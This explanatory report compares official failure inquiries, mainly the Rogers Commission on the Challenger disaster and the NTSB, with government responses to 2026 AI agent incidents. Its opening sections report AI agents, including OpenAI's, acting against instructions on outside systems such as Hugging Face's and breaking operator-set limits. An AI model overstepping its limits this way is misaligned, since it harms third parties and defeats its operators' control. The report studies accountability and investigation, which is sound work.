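# Government failure investigations, from the Challenger inquiry to the AI agent incidents of 2026

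## What is a government failure investigation?

A failure investigation is an official inquiry that establishes what went wrong, why, and what should change. Six days after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, President Ronald Reagan created a commission to investigate. In 2026, AI agents from several developers acted against instructions on outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. As of early December, there is no public record of any government appointing a comparable body to investigate these incidents.

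Governments responded to the AI incidents by other routes. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) listed the official inquiries into the Hugging Face case at the start of November: a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, the federal consumer protection and competition regulator), a coalition of state attorneys general, and four attorneys general acting individually. In September, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that some experts were calling for a new federal investigative agency.

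### Agents, near misses and root causes

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Unlike a simple chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent with a goal can write some code, run it, read the error message and try something else. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) points out that developers train agents to persist through difficult tasks. Operators also often leave them considerable freedom in how they do the task. An agent incident is an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set.

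A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Safety researchers care about near misses because they are much more common than harmful events, so an authority that waits for casualties ignores most of the available evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews incident reporting in nine US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides. It cites a hospital study which found that 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and another estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

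The root cause of a failure is a condition without which it would not have happened. Suppose a valve sticks and a tank overflows a year after the plant cut its valve inspections. The cut is a better candidate for the root cause than the valve, because a new valve will stick too. Any accident has many such conditions, and choosing one takes judgement. US transport investigators use the less definitive term "probable cause" (unrelated to the police standard of the same name) and can name more than one.

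Where to stop looking for causes is already in dispute for AI incidents. Nguyen and colleagues object to the phrase "rogue agent" because it suggests the cause lies in the model alone, when people at OpenAI, the developer whose agents entered Hugging Face's systems, set the goals and the guardrails. They are right that the search should go beyond the model, but it should also cover why the model took one path and not another, because a developer that cannot explain this will struggle to prevent the next case.

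### Who investigates a disaster

The Challenger commission was an ad hoc commission, a body that a government creates to investigate one event and that dissolves after it reports. Britain has a general statute for such bodies, the *Inquiries Act 2005*, which allows a minister to start an inquiry when events have caused public concern. The minister appoints the chairman and any other members and writes the terms of reference, which state what the inquiry may examine. The chairman can then order people to give evidence and hand over documents. The inquiry produces a report, which usually includes recommendations but is not binding.

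An ad hoc body set up without a statute may have much weaker powers. Reagan's order creating the Challenger commission required federal agencies to supply information but did not give the commission the power to issue subpoenas, which are court-enforceable orders to testify or hand over documents (Reagan Library, 1986). British ministers have sometimes converted an informal inquiry into a statutory one partway through to make sure that witnesses cooperate, as they did with the inquiry into the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting software.

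A permanent board is already in place when an accident happens. The standard example is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has investigated aviation, road, sea, pipeline and rail accidents since 1967. The President nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. Under its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), investigators may enter the accident site, take possession of wreckage and records, question anyone with relevant knowledge, and issue subpoenas. The board publishes its finding of probable cause and makes safety recommendations, but it cannot regulate or fine anyone for causing an accident.

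An agency's own staff can open an enforcement case when they suspect a breach of law, without anyone appointing a panel. In October 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the FTC had demanded records from both developers. State attorneys general have similar powers. Such a case can end in a settlement, an order, a penalty or closure without a public announcement. The agency has to prove a violation, and it has little reason to explain the parts of an accident that broke no rule.

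In a criminal or civil proceeding, a prosecutor or an injured party brings the case and the court compels the evidence. A case that gets far enough ends in a verdict, a sentence or an award of damages. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have often used protective orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects out of public view.

Legislators can also investigate. A committee or its chair opens the inquiry, and in the US a committee can issue subpoenas, hold hearings and publish a report. Many inquiries begin with a weaker step, such as a letter of questions, which by itself does not compel an answer. When Senator Josh Hawley opened his investigation of OpenAI, first reported in *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026), he sent the company 16 questions with a deadline of October 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

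Operators also conduct their own internal reviews. Management chooses the reviewers and decides what to publish. The reviewers can reach staff and records faster than any outsider but have no power over other companies. Internal reviews matter a great deal in the AI cases because nearly all public knowledge of the Hugging Face incident comes from OpenAI's report and a few other documents, most of them from the two companies.

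### Cause and blame

Accident investigators generally do not say whose fault an accident was, and the law supports this. NTSB investigations are fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties", and the board does not conduct them to determine liability or blame. In civil aviation worldwide, Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains. The *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, separates any proceedings over blame from the safety investigation. A British inquiry panel also has no power to determine civil or criminal liability, but it need not withhold a finding just because readers will infer liability from it.

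The main reason is that people who fear punishment stop talking. An engineer who overlooked a warning may be the only person who knows why it was so easy to overlook. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely combine learning with accountability, because the two goals need opposite designs. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. The best evidence comes from aviation. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a confidential reporting system for the industry and removes identifying details from the reports. It has received more than two million reports since 1975, and with some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use them for enforcement. But protection from punishment is evidently not enough, since only 23 of some 800 US railroad companies joined a similar system that NASA runs for railways.

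A lawyer writing for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, in *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*, observes that an NTSB investigation also lacks the safeguards that give every interested party a voice in court. He adds that in most of his cases the lawyers have more time and money to find the cause than the NTSB does, especially with small aircraft. Federal law therefore keeps the board's reports out of civil suits for damages.

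This arrangement burdens victims. In its commentary on the *Inquiries Act 2005*, the British government acknowledged a strong public feeling after controversial events that an inquiry should determine who is to blame, but replied that inquiries are not courts. A bereaved family may therefore receive a full official explanation and still have to prove the case again at its own expense. The arrangement also removes some deterrence. Wei and Heim cite a study in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms became more careful. If so, the threat of enforcement improves safety in a way that a blame-free inquiry cannot.

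Governments usually allow both kinds of investigation and decide which takes priority. An NTSB investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies, except when a crime is suspected. A British minister may suspend an inquiry during a prosecution. In the Hugging Face case, the shortage is of investigations into cause. Every inquiry that Nguyen and colleagues listed is run by an enforcer or a legislator, and the OpenAI staff who know most presumably have good reason to answer through lawyers.

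### Reporting and investigating

Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority that something happened, or a channel for doing so. It does not by itself lead to an investigation, but in US aviation the two are connected. After an accident, the aircraft's operator must file a report within ten days and preserve the wreckage, the recorders and all relevant records until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. The board's investigators then investigate why the accident happened.

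For AI, the second half is mostly missing. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance research organisation, examined how existing law applied to the Hugging Face incident. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent external investigation. California's attorney general later subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, so falling below the reporting threshold did not prevent an enforcement inquiry. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

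Even when reporting is mandatory, the company writing the report often has an interest in making the event look minor. US car makers, facing vague rules on which defect documents to hand over, denied that defects existed and gave the regulator confusing answers. One later recalled vehicles over the same problems the regulator had identified. Wei and Heim use the episode to argue for precise reporting thresholds, but it is at least as good a reason to have investigators who can inspect for themselves.

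### Six features of an inquiry

Six features largely determine what an inquiry can find out and whether anyone acts on it: its independence, its power to compel evidence, its access to technical expertise, its scope, the publication of its findings, and follow-up on its recommendations.

**Independence** matters because the body under investigation usually holds most of the evidence and has the most to lose from it. The appearance of independence matters too. Reagan went outside NASA because he feared that the public would see the agency's own inquiry as a whitewash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Names 12 for Shuttle Probe*. Regulators have a similar problem, because their own lax rules may have contributed to an accident. The NTSB began inside the US Department of Transportation, which regulates transport safety, and Congress moved it out in 1974. NTSB's *History of The National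 Transportation Safety Board* quotes Congress's reasoning that an investigating agency must be "totally separate and independent".

An inquiry can be independent of its subject without being independent of government. A British minister may not appoint a panel member whose direct interest in the matter could reasonably affect the panel's impartiality, but can amend the terms of reference, suspend the inquiry or end it early, after consulting the chairman. These powers are awkward when the subject is the minister's own department, though tolerable when it is a private company. The NTSB has more protection on paper. Under the United States Code's *Other Government Agencies* (2011), no more than three of its five members may come from one party, and the President may remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

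**Power to compel evidence** covers physical evidence as well as testimony. If someone defies an NTSB subpoena, the board can go to a federal court, which can punish continued refusal as contempt. The board alone decides how and when to test the physical evidence. After an agent incident, the closest equivalent to wreckage is the transcript, the record of an agent's reasoning and actions during one run. The developer normally holds the transcript, and a subpoena is of little use once the developer has deleted it. GovAI therefore wants the law to specify which data developers must keep.

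**Access to technical expertise** is hard to combine with independence, because the people who understand a complex machine best tend to work for its maker. The NTSB uses a party system, in which the companies involved contribute technical staff to an investigation that the board controls. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party, and a company that reviews its own conduct must give the board the findings. Critics still worry about reliance on experts whose employers have a stake in the outcome. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* notes that some critics preferred closer ties with government laboratories and universities.

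An investigation's **scope** is what its terms of reference allow it to examine. A British panel can use its powers only within those terms, so a minister who asks only about a component may never learn about the managers who approved it. In a voluntary inquiry, the company can negotiate the scope. GovAI found that the investigations of the 2026 incidents produced concrete lessons, but that their narrow scope left important questions open.

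**Publication** lets outsiders check the findings and other companies learn from them. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from the airline pilots' federation IFALPA, summarises Annex 13's timetable: a preliminary report of the facts within 30 days and a public final report within 12 months, with a public interim statement on each anniversary if the investigation takes longer. The common objection is that publication could reveal trade secrets, which is a serious concern for AI developers. The NTSB may disclose confidential commercial information when a key finding depends on it, but must give the company at least ten days' notice first.

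**Follow-up of recommendations** is the main weakness of ad hoc commissions. Neither they nor the NTSB can order anyone to adopt a recommendation, but a permanent board can still press for it years later, while a commission has to rely on someone else to do so. A week after receiving the Challenger report, Reagan gave NASA's administrator 30 days to explain how the agency would carry out the recommendations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Asks NASA Report in 30 Days*. The commission was due to terminate 60 days after reporting, about three weeks after NASA's deadline.

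## How was the Rogers Commission set up, and how did it work?

Challenger lifted off from Kennedy Space Center in Florida at 11:38 a.m. on January 28, 1986. The temperature had fallen below freezing overnight, and there was ice on the launch pad. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people aboard died: Francis Scobee, Michael Smith, Ellison Onizuka, Judith Resnik, Ronald McNair, Gregory Jarvis and Christa McAuliffe, a teacher who had planned to give lessons from orbit.

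The failure began in one of the two solid-fuel boosters attached to the shuttle's external fuel tank. Morton Thiokol, a contractor with a plant in Utah, made the booster motors in steel segments, and crews at Kennedy stacked the segments. At each joint, the rim of one segment fitted into a groove in the next. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, were meant to keep the burning gas from escaping.

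The seal had to form very quickly because the gas pressure that pushed the first O-ring into the gap at ignition also made the steel casing bulge, which widened the gap. Larry Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, gave the dimensions in testimony printed in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). Assembly squeezed the O-ring by at least 20 thousandths of an inch. Under pressure, the joint opened by an average of 42 thousandths in one set of measurements and 60 in another. The ring therefore had to move to keep the joint closed, and cold rubber moves slowly. Mulloy put the O-rings at about 25°F at launch, compared with 53°F on the coldest earlier flight.

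### What the order said

Reagan's *Executive Order 12546* (1986), dated February 3, directed the commission to establish the probable cause or causes of the accident and to recommend "corrective or other action". The final report was due to both the President and the head of NASA within 120 days.

That wording did not confine the inquiry to hardware, and the Rogers Commission interpreted it "somewhat broadly", in the words of its report's preface. The commission also considered safety problems that had played no part in the accident, but left out NASA's budget and matters it thought belonged to Congress. Congress agreed to wait for the commission's findings before deciding what else to do.

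The order required federal agencies such as NASA, but not private companies such as Thiokol, to supply information. The commission had no subpoena power, though the White House spokesman said Reagan would grant it if needed, according to the Los Angeles Times. Thiokol's people appeared before the commission without a subpoena.

There was no budget figure either. NASA, the agency under investigation, was to supply the commission's funds, facilities, staff and administrative services. NASA's administrator also took over most of the President's duties towards the commission under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law on outside advisory bodies. The members served unpaid, though private citizens among them could claim travel expenses. This made the commission surprisingly dependent on NASA on paper, but it was probably protected in practice because its members answered to the President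 and it found most of its investigators outside NASA.

### Members and staff

The chairman, William Rogers, was a lawyer who had been Attorney General under Eisenhower and Secretary of State under Nixon. Neil Armstrong, the first man to walk on the moon, was vice chairman. Reagan named 12 members at first, and the commission ended up with 13, although the order allowed up to 20. Rogers told senators that a much larger group would not have worked as well.

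Several members had ties to NASA, though the report's preface describes them as "persons not connected with the mission". Sally Ride was still an astronaut and Armstrong was a former one. Eugene Covert, an aeronautics professor at MIT, and Robert Rummel, an aerospace engineer, both held NASA medals. Major General Donald Kutyna ran the Air Force's space systems, and the Defense Department planned to use a third of the shuttle's capacity. Joseph Sutter and Albert Wheelon were executives at Boeing and Hughes Aircraft. The official biographies show no such tie for Richard Feynman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Caltech, or for Robert Hotz, who had edited the magazine Aviation Week for 27 years.

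It would have been hard to find 13 people who understood the shuttle and had never worked with NASA. Receiving a medal also did not make anyone a defender of the agency. *Challenger calamity*, an August 1986 article in the American Institute of Physics magazine Physics Today, reports that Covert had led a panel whose 1979 studies raised concerns about NASA's habit of building the shuttle without first testing each component separately. Ride's position was the most delicate because she was investigating her own employer. She was also an astronaut whose own life depended on the findings.

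The executive director, Alton Keel, joined on February 10 from the White House budget office and began gathering about 15 experienced investigators from government agencies and the armed forces. The staff list in the commission's report includes four FBI agents, a Justice Department lawyer who handled evidence analysis, and a metallurgist from the NTSB. It also includes an active astronaut, who worked as an investigator, and several NASA secretaries and travel clerks. By AIP's count, the staff eventually grew to 43 full-time members and about 140 part-time specialists.

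### A week of relying on NASA

At first the commission planned to supervise NASA's own investigation. On February 5 NASA set up a task force for it under Jesse Moore, the official in charge of space flight. Moore had helped run the meeting on the afternoon of January 27 where managers decided to try to launch the next day.

Rogers opened the first public hearing on February 6 by saying that the commission would rely "in large part" on NASA's investigations, although it could seek other evidence, according to the commission's transcript. NASA's witnesses took an oath and then mostly explained how the shuttle programme worked. Moore apologised for the number of acronyms, and Rogers had to ask him what STS stood for (Space Transportation System, the official name for the shuttle and everything that supports it).

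The next day the commissioners heard about sabotage. The Kennedy Space Center's head of security had found no evidence of it, but he described the Soviet ships offshore, a doubtful sighting of a small boat and about a hundred crank letters. Rogers wanted a complete file on each, according to the Rogers Commission's transcript. He reminded the commissioners that people had criticised the Warren Commission, which investigated President Kennedy's assassination, for years over leads it had supposedly failed to pursue. He expected to work mainly by ruling out possible causes.

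Then the New York Times obtained internal NASA documents about problems with the O-rings. NASA's acting administrator, William Graham, learned of the coming story on the afternoon of Saturday, February 8, and phoned Rogers. Rogers called a closed session for Monday and a public one for Tuesday.

He was plainly annoyed that NASA had not raised the subject itself. He told the agency's officials that the commission did not want to have to ask for everything in advance, but assured them that the procedure was "not adversarial". NASA handed over the documents it had found so far, including a July 1985 memo by a budget analyst. A NASA official urged the commissioners to discount the memo because its author had only just arrived.

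### The engineers' objection

Commissioners asked about temperature well before anyone mentioned a dispute. Kutyna asked how cold the O-rings had been. Feynman wanted to know how fast a squeezed ring springs back when it is cold, because a delay of even a fraction of a second might let gas through. He had seen data on how far cold O-rings recovered their shape but none on how quickly. Rogers told NASA to deal with Feynman directly and let him brief the others.

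Ride asked whether there were any internal memos about O-rings at low temperatures. The director of Marshall then recalled a discussion with Thiokol shortly before the launch, and Mulloy described it. On the evening of January 27, he said, Thiokol had held a teleconference with Marshall and Kennedy to point out that the O-rings would be colder at launch than on any previous flight. After the discussion "we all concluded that there was no problem", and Thiokol confirmed this in writing.

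Some minutes later Mulloy told the chairman that Allan McDonald, who directed the booster motor project at Thiokol, wanted to make a point. McDonald said that Thiokol had that evening recommended against launching below 53°F. Rogers asked him to stand up and say it again, louder.

McDonald then explained how the company had reversed itself. After a January 1985 launch with the O-rings at 53°F, engineers had found soot beyond the first ring, which meant hot gas had got past it. Thiokol had also run bench tests in which engineers squeezed a ring between two plates and quickly released it, and the cold rubber responded slowly. NASA's managers found the data inconclusive, because the next worst leak had come on a launch at 75°F, and they asked Thiokol to reassess. Thiokol's managers in Utah left the call for what was meant to be five minutes and returned about half an hour later with a recommendation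 to launch. Joe Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president, signed it.

The leak on a warm launch, at 75°F, was a fair point but did not carry much weight. Feynman replied on the spot that it might have had some other cause, in which case it gave no reassurance about the cold. The engineers had known that every effect of cold was "in the wrong direction" and that the forecast was far outside their experience, but McDonald did not claim they had known at what temperature the seal would fail. The dispute was, in effect, over the burden of proof, since Thiokol's engineers wanted evidence that the launch was safe and NASA had asked them for evidence that it was not.

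McDonald had been in Florida that night and had not heard the discussion in Utah, so Rogers treated this part of his account as hearsay and wanted to hear from the people who had made the decision.

### The glass of ice water

The public session followed on Tuesday, February 11, in front of television cameras. During a lull, Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring in a clamp, left it in a glass of ice water for a minute and took the clamp off. According to AIP, the rubber stayed flat and took several seconds to return to its shape. Feynman said, "I believe that has some significance for our problem."

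Thiokol's engineers had run a more careful version of Feynman's experiment months earlier, and McDonald had described their tests in the closed session. Feynman himself had come to the O-rings through NASA's documents and a question he had asked the day before. His demonstration, which people often remember as the moment he solved the case, made the physics obvious to viewers who could not have followed Mulloy's charts. It did not reveal the more damaging fact, still secret, that the engineers had warned of the danger before the launch.

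### Taking over the investigation

The commission flew to Kennedy for two more closed sessions. On February 13 NASA showed the commissioners film, video and telemetry, the first evidence they had seen that the booster joint might have started the accident. A puff of black smoke had appeared at the right booster within a second of ignition.

The Rogers Commission's transcript covers the session of February 14, when the commissioners questioned people who had taken part in the teleconference. Rogers began by saying that the session was informal and that nobody would be under oath. He changed his mind partway through Mulloy's account, since earlier witnesses had taken the oath and the difference might later look odd, and nine people from Thiokol stood up to take it. Nobody had recorded the call, which had about 30 participants, so the commissioners asked for everyone's notes to compare them.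 When a witness said that he had called "the facility", Rogers told him to use names, so that the record would have "people instead of buildings". This time Mulloy said clearly that Thiokol's engineering department had advised against the launch.

Thiokol attended at NASA's invitation. Moore had invited four of its employees to the February 10 session, and a Marshall manager proposed the order of speakers at Kennedy. The company had good reason to cooperate, because NASA was its customer and the commission had been offered subpoena power. But Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who had opposed the launch, said that Thiokol's managers and lawyers advised the engineers to answer only yes or no and to volunteer nothing, according to the engineering site GlobalSpec. The company later told Congress that it had advised its employees to speak the truth. On February 19, in a closed interview at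 Marshall, Boisjoly handed over his memos and activity reports.

The commission could have subpoenaed those papers from the company, but only if it knew what to ask for. It knew because McDonald had spoken up without being called on.

After the Kennedy testimony the commissioners met alone. On February 15 Rogers announced that the decision process leading up to the launch "may have been flawed", and that he had asked NASA to keep everyone who had taken part in it off its internal investigating teams. According to the commission's own account, its members then changed from overseers to "active investigators". They divided into four panels, and NASA reorganised its investigation to match.

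| Panel | Chair | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Development and Production | Joseph Sutter | How NASA and its contractors had acquired, tested and certified the shuttle's parts |
| Pre-Launch Activities | David Acheson, a lawyer | Assembly, launch readiness and security at Kennedy |
| Mission Planning and Operations | Sally Ride | Planning, schedule pressure and crew safety |
| Accident Analysis | Donald Kutyna | The physical cause |

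Rogers and Armstrong defended the new arrangement before a Senate subcommittee on February 18, in hearings published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Space Shuttle Accident* (1986). Senator Al Gore worried that NASA was excluding the engineers who knew the most. Armstrong answered that accident investigators commonly exclude people from the chain of command so that nobody has to judge his own earlier actions. Rogers added that the engineers would still provide information. This division of roles seems right, because the inquiry could not do without McDonald and Mulloy as witnesses, but neither could have run it.

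Senator Ernest Hollings complained instead that presidential commissions get whatever the agency chooses to give them. He wanted 15 or 16 investigators, with four or five at Cape Canaveral and others at Marshall, Thiokol's plant in Utah and NASA headquarters, eating lunch with the people who worked there and listening. Rogers, a former prosecutor, replied that he had lately found it more useful to put 40 people in a room and question them together. At that point the commission still had no office and almost no staff. But in the following weeks it sent investigators to interview people individually, 37 about the teleconference and 30 about the assembly of the right booster.

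### Public hearings and private preparation

Rogers also refused to let the senators' staff read the closed transcripts. He cited the separation of powers, but he also wanted to be fair to the people involved. He promised that everything would eventually be public, but he wanted to assemble the facts in private first and then present them in an order people could follow, with a proper hearing for anyone who came out badly.

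The drawback of this method was that rumours spread before the commission addressed them. On February 18 Gore quoted press reports of heated arguments on the night before the launch. Rogers declined to discuss them, but within days he confirmed the main points. According to a February 21 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, a commission spokesman read out a statement from Rogers that Thiokol had first advised against launching, and that a number of its engineers still objected after the company reversed its position.

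The public hearings on the launch decision ran from February 25 to 27, with witnesses from Thiokol, NASA and Rockwell, which built the orbiter and had worried about ice on the pad. The record includes McDonald's notes of January 27, which begin with a call from a colleague in Utah about the forecast cold. Boisjoly also testified. In *Telecon Meeting*, a later account, he says that engineers spent January 27 trying to persuade their own engineering managers not to launch below 53°F. He was thinking of the hardware he had inspected after the cold launch of January 1985, which showed signs of a massive gas leak.

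Details of earlier problems with the joint also began to emerge at these hearings. The commission decided to document how much Thiokol and NASA had known, and for how long.

The panels did most of the remaining work, meeting from early March to mid-April. Kutyna's panel established exactly how Challenger had been built and processed, listed every departure from normal, drew up scenarios that might have led to the accident and tested which of them fitted. NASA and Thiokol ran the tests on the booster motor, while a team of outside rocket specialists, some of them unpaid, observed and interpreted the tests for the commission. Sutter's panel toured the contractors' plants, including the Kentucky company that made the O-rings.

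According to the report's appendix on the commission's activities, the commission interviewed more than 160 people and held more than 35 formal panel sessions, which together produced almost 12,000 pages of transcript. Its full hearings added 2,800 more. It also collected almost 6,300 documents, with over 122,000 pages. Its numbered documents now fill 148 boxes, according to the National Archives' *Records of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. More than 1,300 NASA employees, 1,600 people from other government agencies and 3,100 from NASA's contractors supported the investigation. The commission therefore depended on NASA for labour and data throughout, though after February 15 it decided what to look for and checked the results.

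### Findings and recommendations

The report is dated June 6, 1986, three days after the order's deadline but 120 days after the members took their oath.

The commission found that the physical cause of the accident was a leak of hot gas through the joint between the two lowest segments of the right booster. It blamed the joint's design, which was too sensitive to temperature and several other factors, including the exact dimensions of the parts and wear from reuse. Two engineers at Marshall had urged a redesign in 1977, four years before the first shuttle flight. In December 1982 NASA formally recognised that the joint's second O-ring might not work as a backup, but it continued to fly the shuttle.

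The Rogers Commission called the launch decision a contributing cause of the accident. "The decision to launch the Challenger was flawed," it wrote, because the people who made it did not know the recent history of the O-rings, Thiokol's first written recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. They also did not clearly understand Rockwell's concern about the ice. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. It traced their ignorance largely to Marshall, where managers tended to deal with problems internally rather than report them to their superiors. The Christian Science Monitor's *Shuttle panel lays NASA's faults bare* quotes the commissioners expressing surprise that, in many hours of testimony, nobody had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

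The report made nine recommendations, here in shortened form:

1. Redesign the booster joint or eliminate it, under independent oversight.
2. Give the shuttle programme manager real authority over NASA's separate centres, put astronauts into management and create a shuttle safety panel.
3. Review all the parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle or end a mission, and have outsiders audit the review.
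4. Set up a safety office whose head reports directly to NASA's administrator.
5. End Marshall's isolation, and record the meetings that clear a shuttle for flight.
6. Improve the tyres, brakes and steering for landing.
7. Work towards a way for crews to escape during gliding flight, and better options if engines fail early in the ascent.
8. Stop relying on the shuttle as the country's main launch vehicle, and set a flight rate that NASA's resources can support.
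9. Tighten maintenance, and stop taking parts from one orbiter to repair another.

Only the first of these recommendations deals with the part that failed. Several, such as the one on brakes, have nothing to do with the cause of the accident and were included because the commissioners read their mandate broadly. Feynman added his own, harsher observations on the shuttle's reliability in an appendix.

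The commission was about to dissolve, and it named an outside body, the National Research Council, to check NASA's work on its first and third recommendations. The council's audit committee for the third recommendation first met on September 22, 1986.

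## How well did the Rogers Commission do?

The commission found the physical cause of the accident, and a later congressional investigation confirmed it. NASA then redesigned the boosters and reorganised its safety work. But in 2003 it lost another shuttle, Columbia, to a different fault. Investigators found that many of the organisational weaknesses of 1986 had persisted or returned.

### The O-rings and the cold

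On the night before the launch, the people on the teleconference had to judge whether cold made the O-rings more likely to fail. They compared the earlier flights on which hot gas had damaged the rings, and in this comparison temperature hardly seemed to matter. The Rogers Commission agreed that the damage showed no irregular pattern across the joint temperatures at those launches, which ran from 53°F to 75°F.

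The comparison left out every flight without damage. When the commission plotted all 24 earlier flights, the link with cold became plain.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The commission concluded that damage was "almost a certainty" below 65°F. Four flights are weak evidence for near-certainty, and all four shuttles had landed safely, so a manager could not have judged from the chart alone how likely a disaster was.

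In 1989, three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, estimated how the risk of a catastrophic O-ring failure depended on launch temperature. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard way of relating the probability of an event to a measurement such as temperature, to data from 23 of the earlier launches. They put the risk at 13% or more for a launch at 31°F, and estimated that waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. The 13% figure could be well off, because it is an extrapolation to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, but even a much smaller risk would have justified a delay.

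NASA and Thiokol had all the temperature data before the accident, but the commission found that neither had compared temperature with O-ring damage across all flights. The commission had the time and the complete record to do so. The complete record mattered because flights without problems produce no problem reports. If investigators had asked only for documents about O-ring damage, they would have received the same misleading sample that the managers used.

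Access to the files also let the commission trace how NASA's standards had slipped. In 1984 NASA accepted some erosion because its analysis put the worst case at 0.090 inches and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing. Alton Keel, the commission's executive director, pointed out that this was a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring in one of the nozzle joints eroded by 0.171 inches, although the latest model had predicted a maximum of 0.070. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row.

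On January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the O-ring problem as closed. Thiokol had asked for the closure in December, while its engineers were still looking for a repair, but NASA's managers told the commission that the listing was a clerical error. Rogers asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request, why he would close an unsolved problem, and Russell said he had been asked to do it.

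### Feynman's appendix

Feynman wanted to know whether the boosters were a special case. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which became Appendix F of the commission's report, he compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and management at 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

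In *An Outsider's Inside View of the Challenger Inquiry*, Feynman (1988) describes asking three engineers and their manager at Marshall to write down the probability that the main engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him for a figure, he said that he was 100 percent confident, then "minus epsilon", and finally that epsilon was 1 in 100,000.

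Engineers disagreed with one another as well as with managers. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put the risk at 1 in 10,000, closer to the estimate from NASA's management than to the one from Marshall's own staff. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought it was 1 or 2 in 100.

Management had very little evidence for its figure. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that great care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the failure rate for a mature rocket below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets were uncrewed, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

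The shuttle's later record supported the more pessimistic estimates of its risk. Columbia, the second shuttle lost, was destroyed on the program's 113th flight. If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two losses in that many flights would have been less than one in a million.

Feynman also attacked how NASA reasoned about damage. Erosion had reached a third of an O-ring's radius, and in a test a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The beam was not designed to crack, so the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

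He found similar reasoning about the main engines. NASA had originally wanted sample parts to run for twice as long as it would allow in flight. After some turbine blades cracked at 1,375 seconds of equivalent full-power running, NASA made that the limit. But he was satisfied with the shuttle's flight software, where engineers and managers communicated well and did not relax their criteria.

### The fight over publication

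By Feynman's account, he sent his text to Keel, who promised to show it to everyone, but Feynman later found that the other commissioners had not seen it. After reading it, some wanted it in the main report. Feynman settled for an appendix, and then Keel crossed out whole sections, saying they repeated the main report.

Rogers proposed a tenth recommendation, that the government and the nation should continue to support NASA. The commission had never discussed this at a meeting, and Feynman thought it went beyond the President's instructions. It also reminded him of a NASA briefing that had listed serious faults in the seals and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. David Acheson argued that a presidential commission, unlike a scientific one, should "say something for the President".

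Feynman telegraphed Rogers that he wanted his signature off the report unless the commission dropped the tenth recommendation and ran his appendix without further changes. Donald Kutyna carried messages between them. In the end, the commission included the appendix and turned the recommendation into a "concluding thought" in which it "urges" support for NASA, instead of "strongly recommends" as in the draft.

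Rogers was cautious because, as AIP reported at the time, he worried that a combative report would make NASA unite in defense of its practices. Several other members also disliked the tone of Feynman's appendix. But the appendix does not seem to have done the harm they feared. Feynman released it at a news conference the day after the main report came out, and within days Reagan directed NASA to carry out the commission's recommendations.

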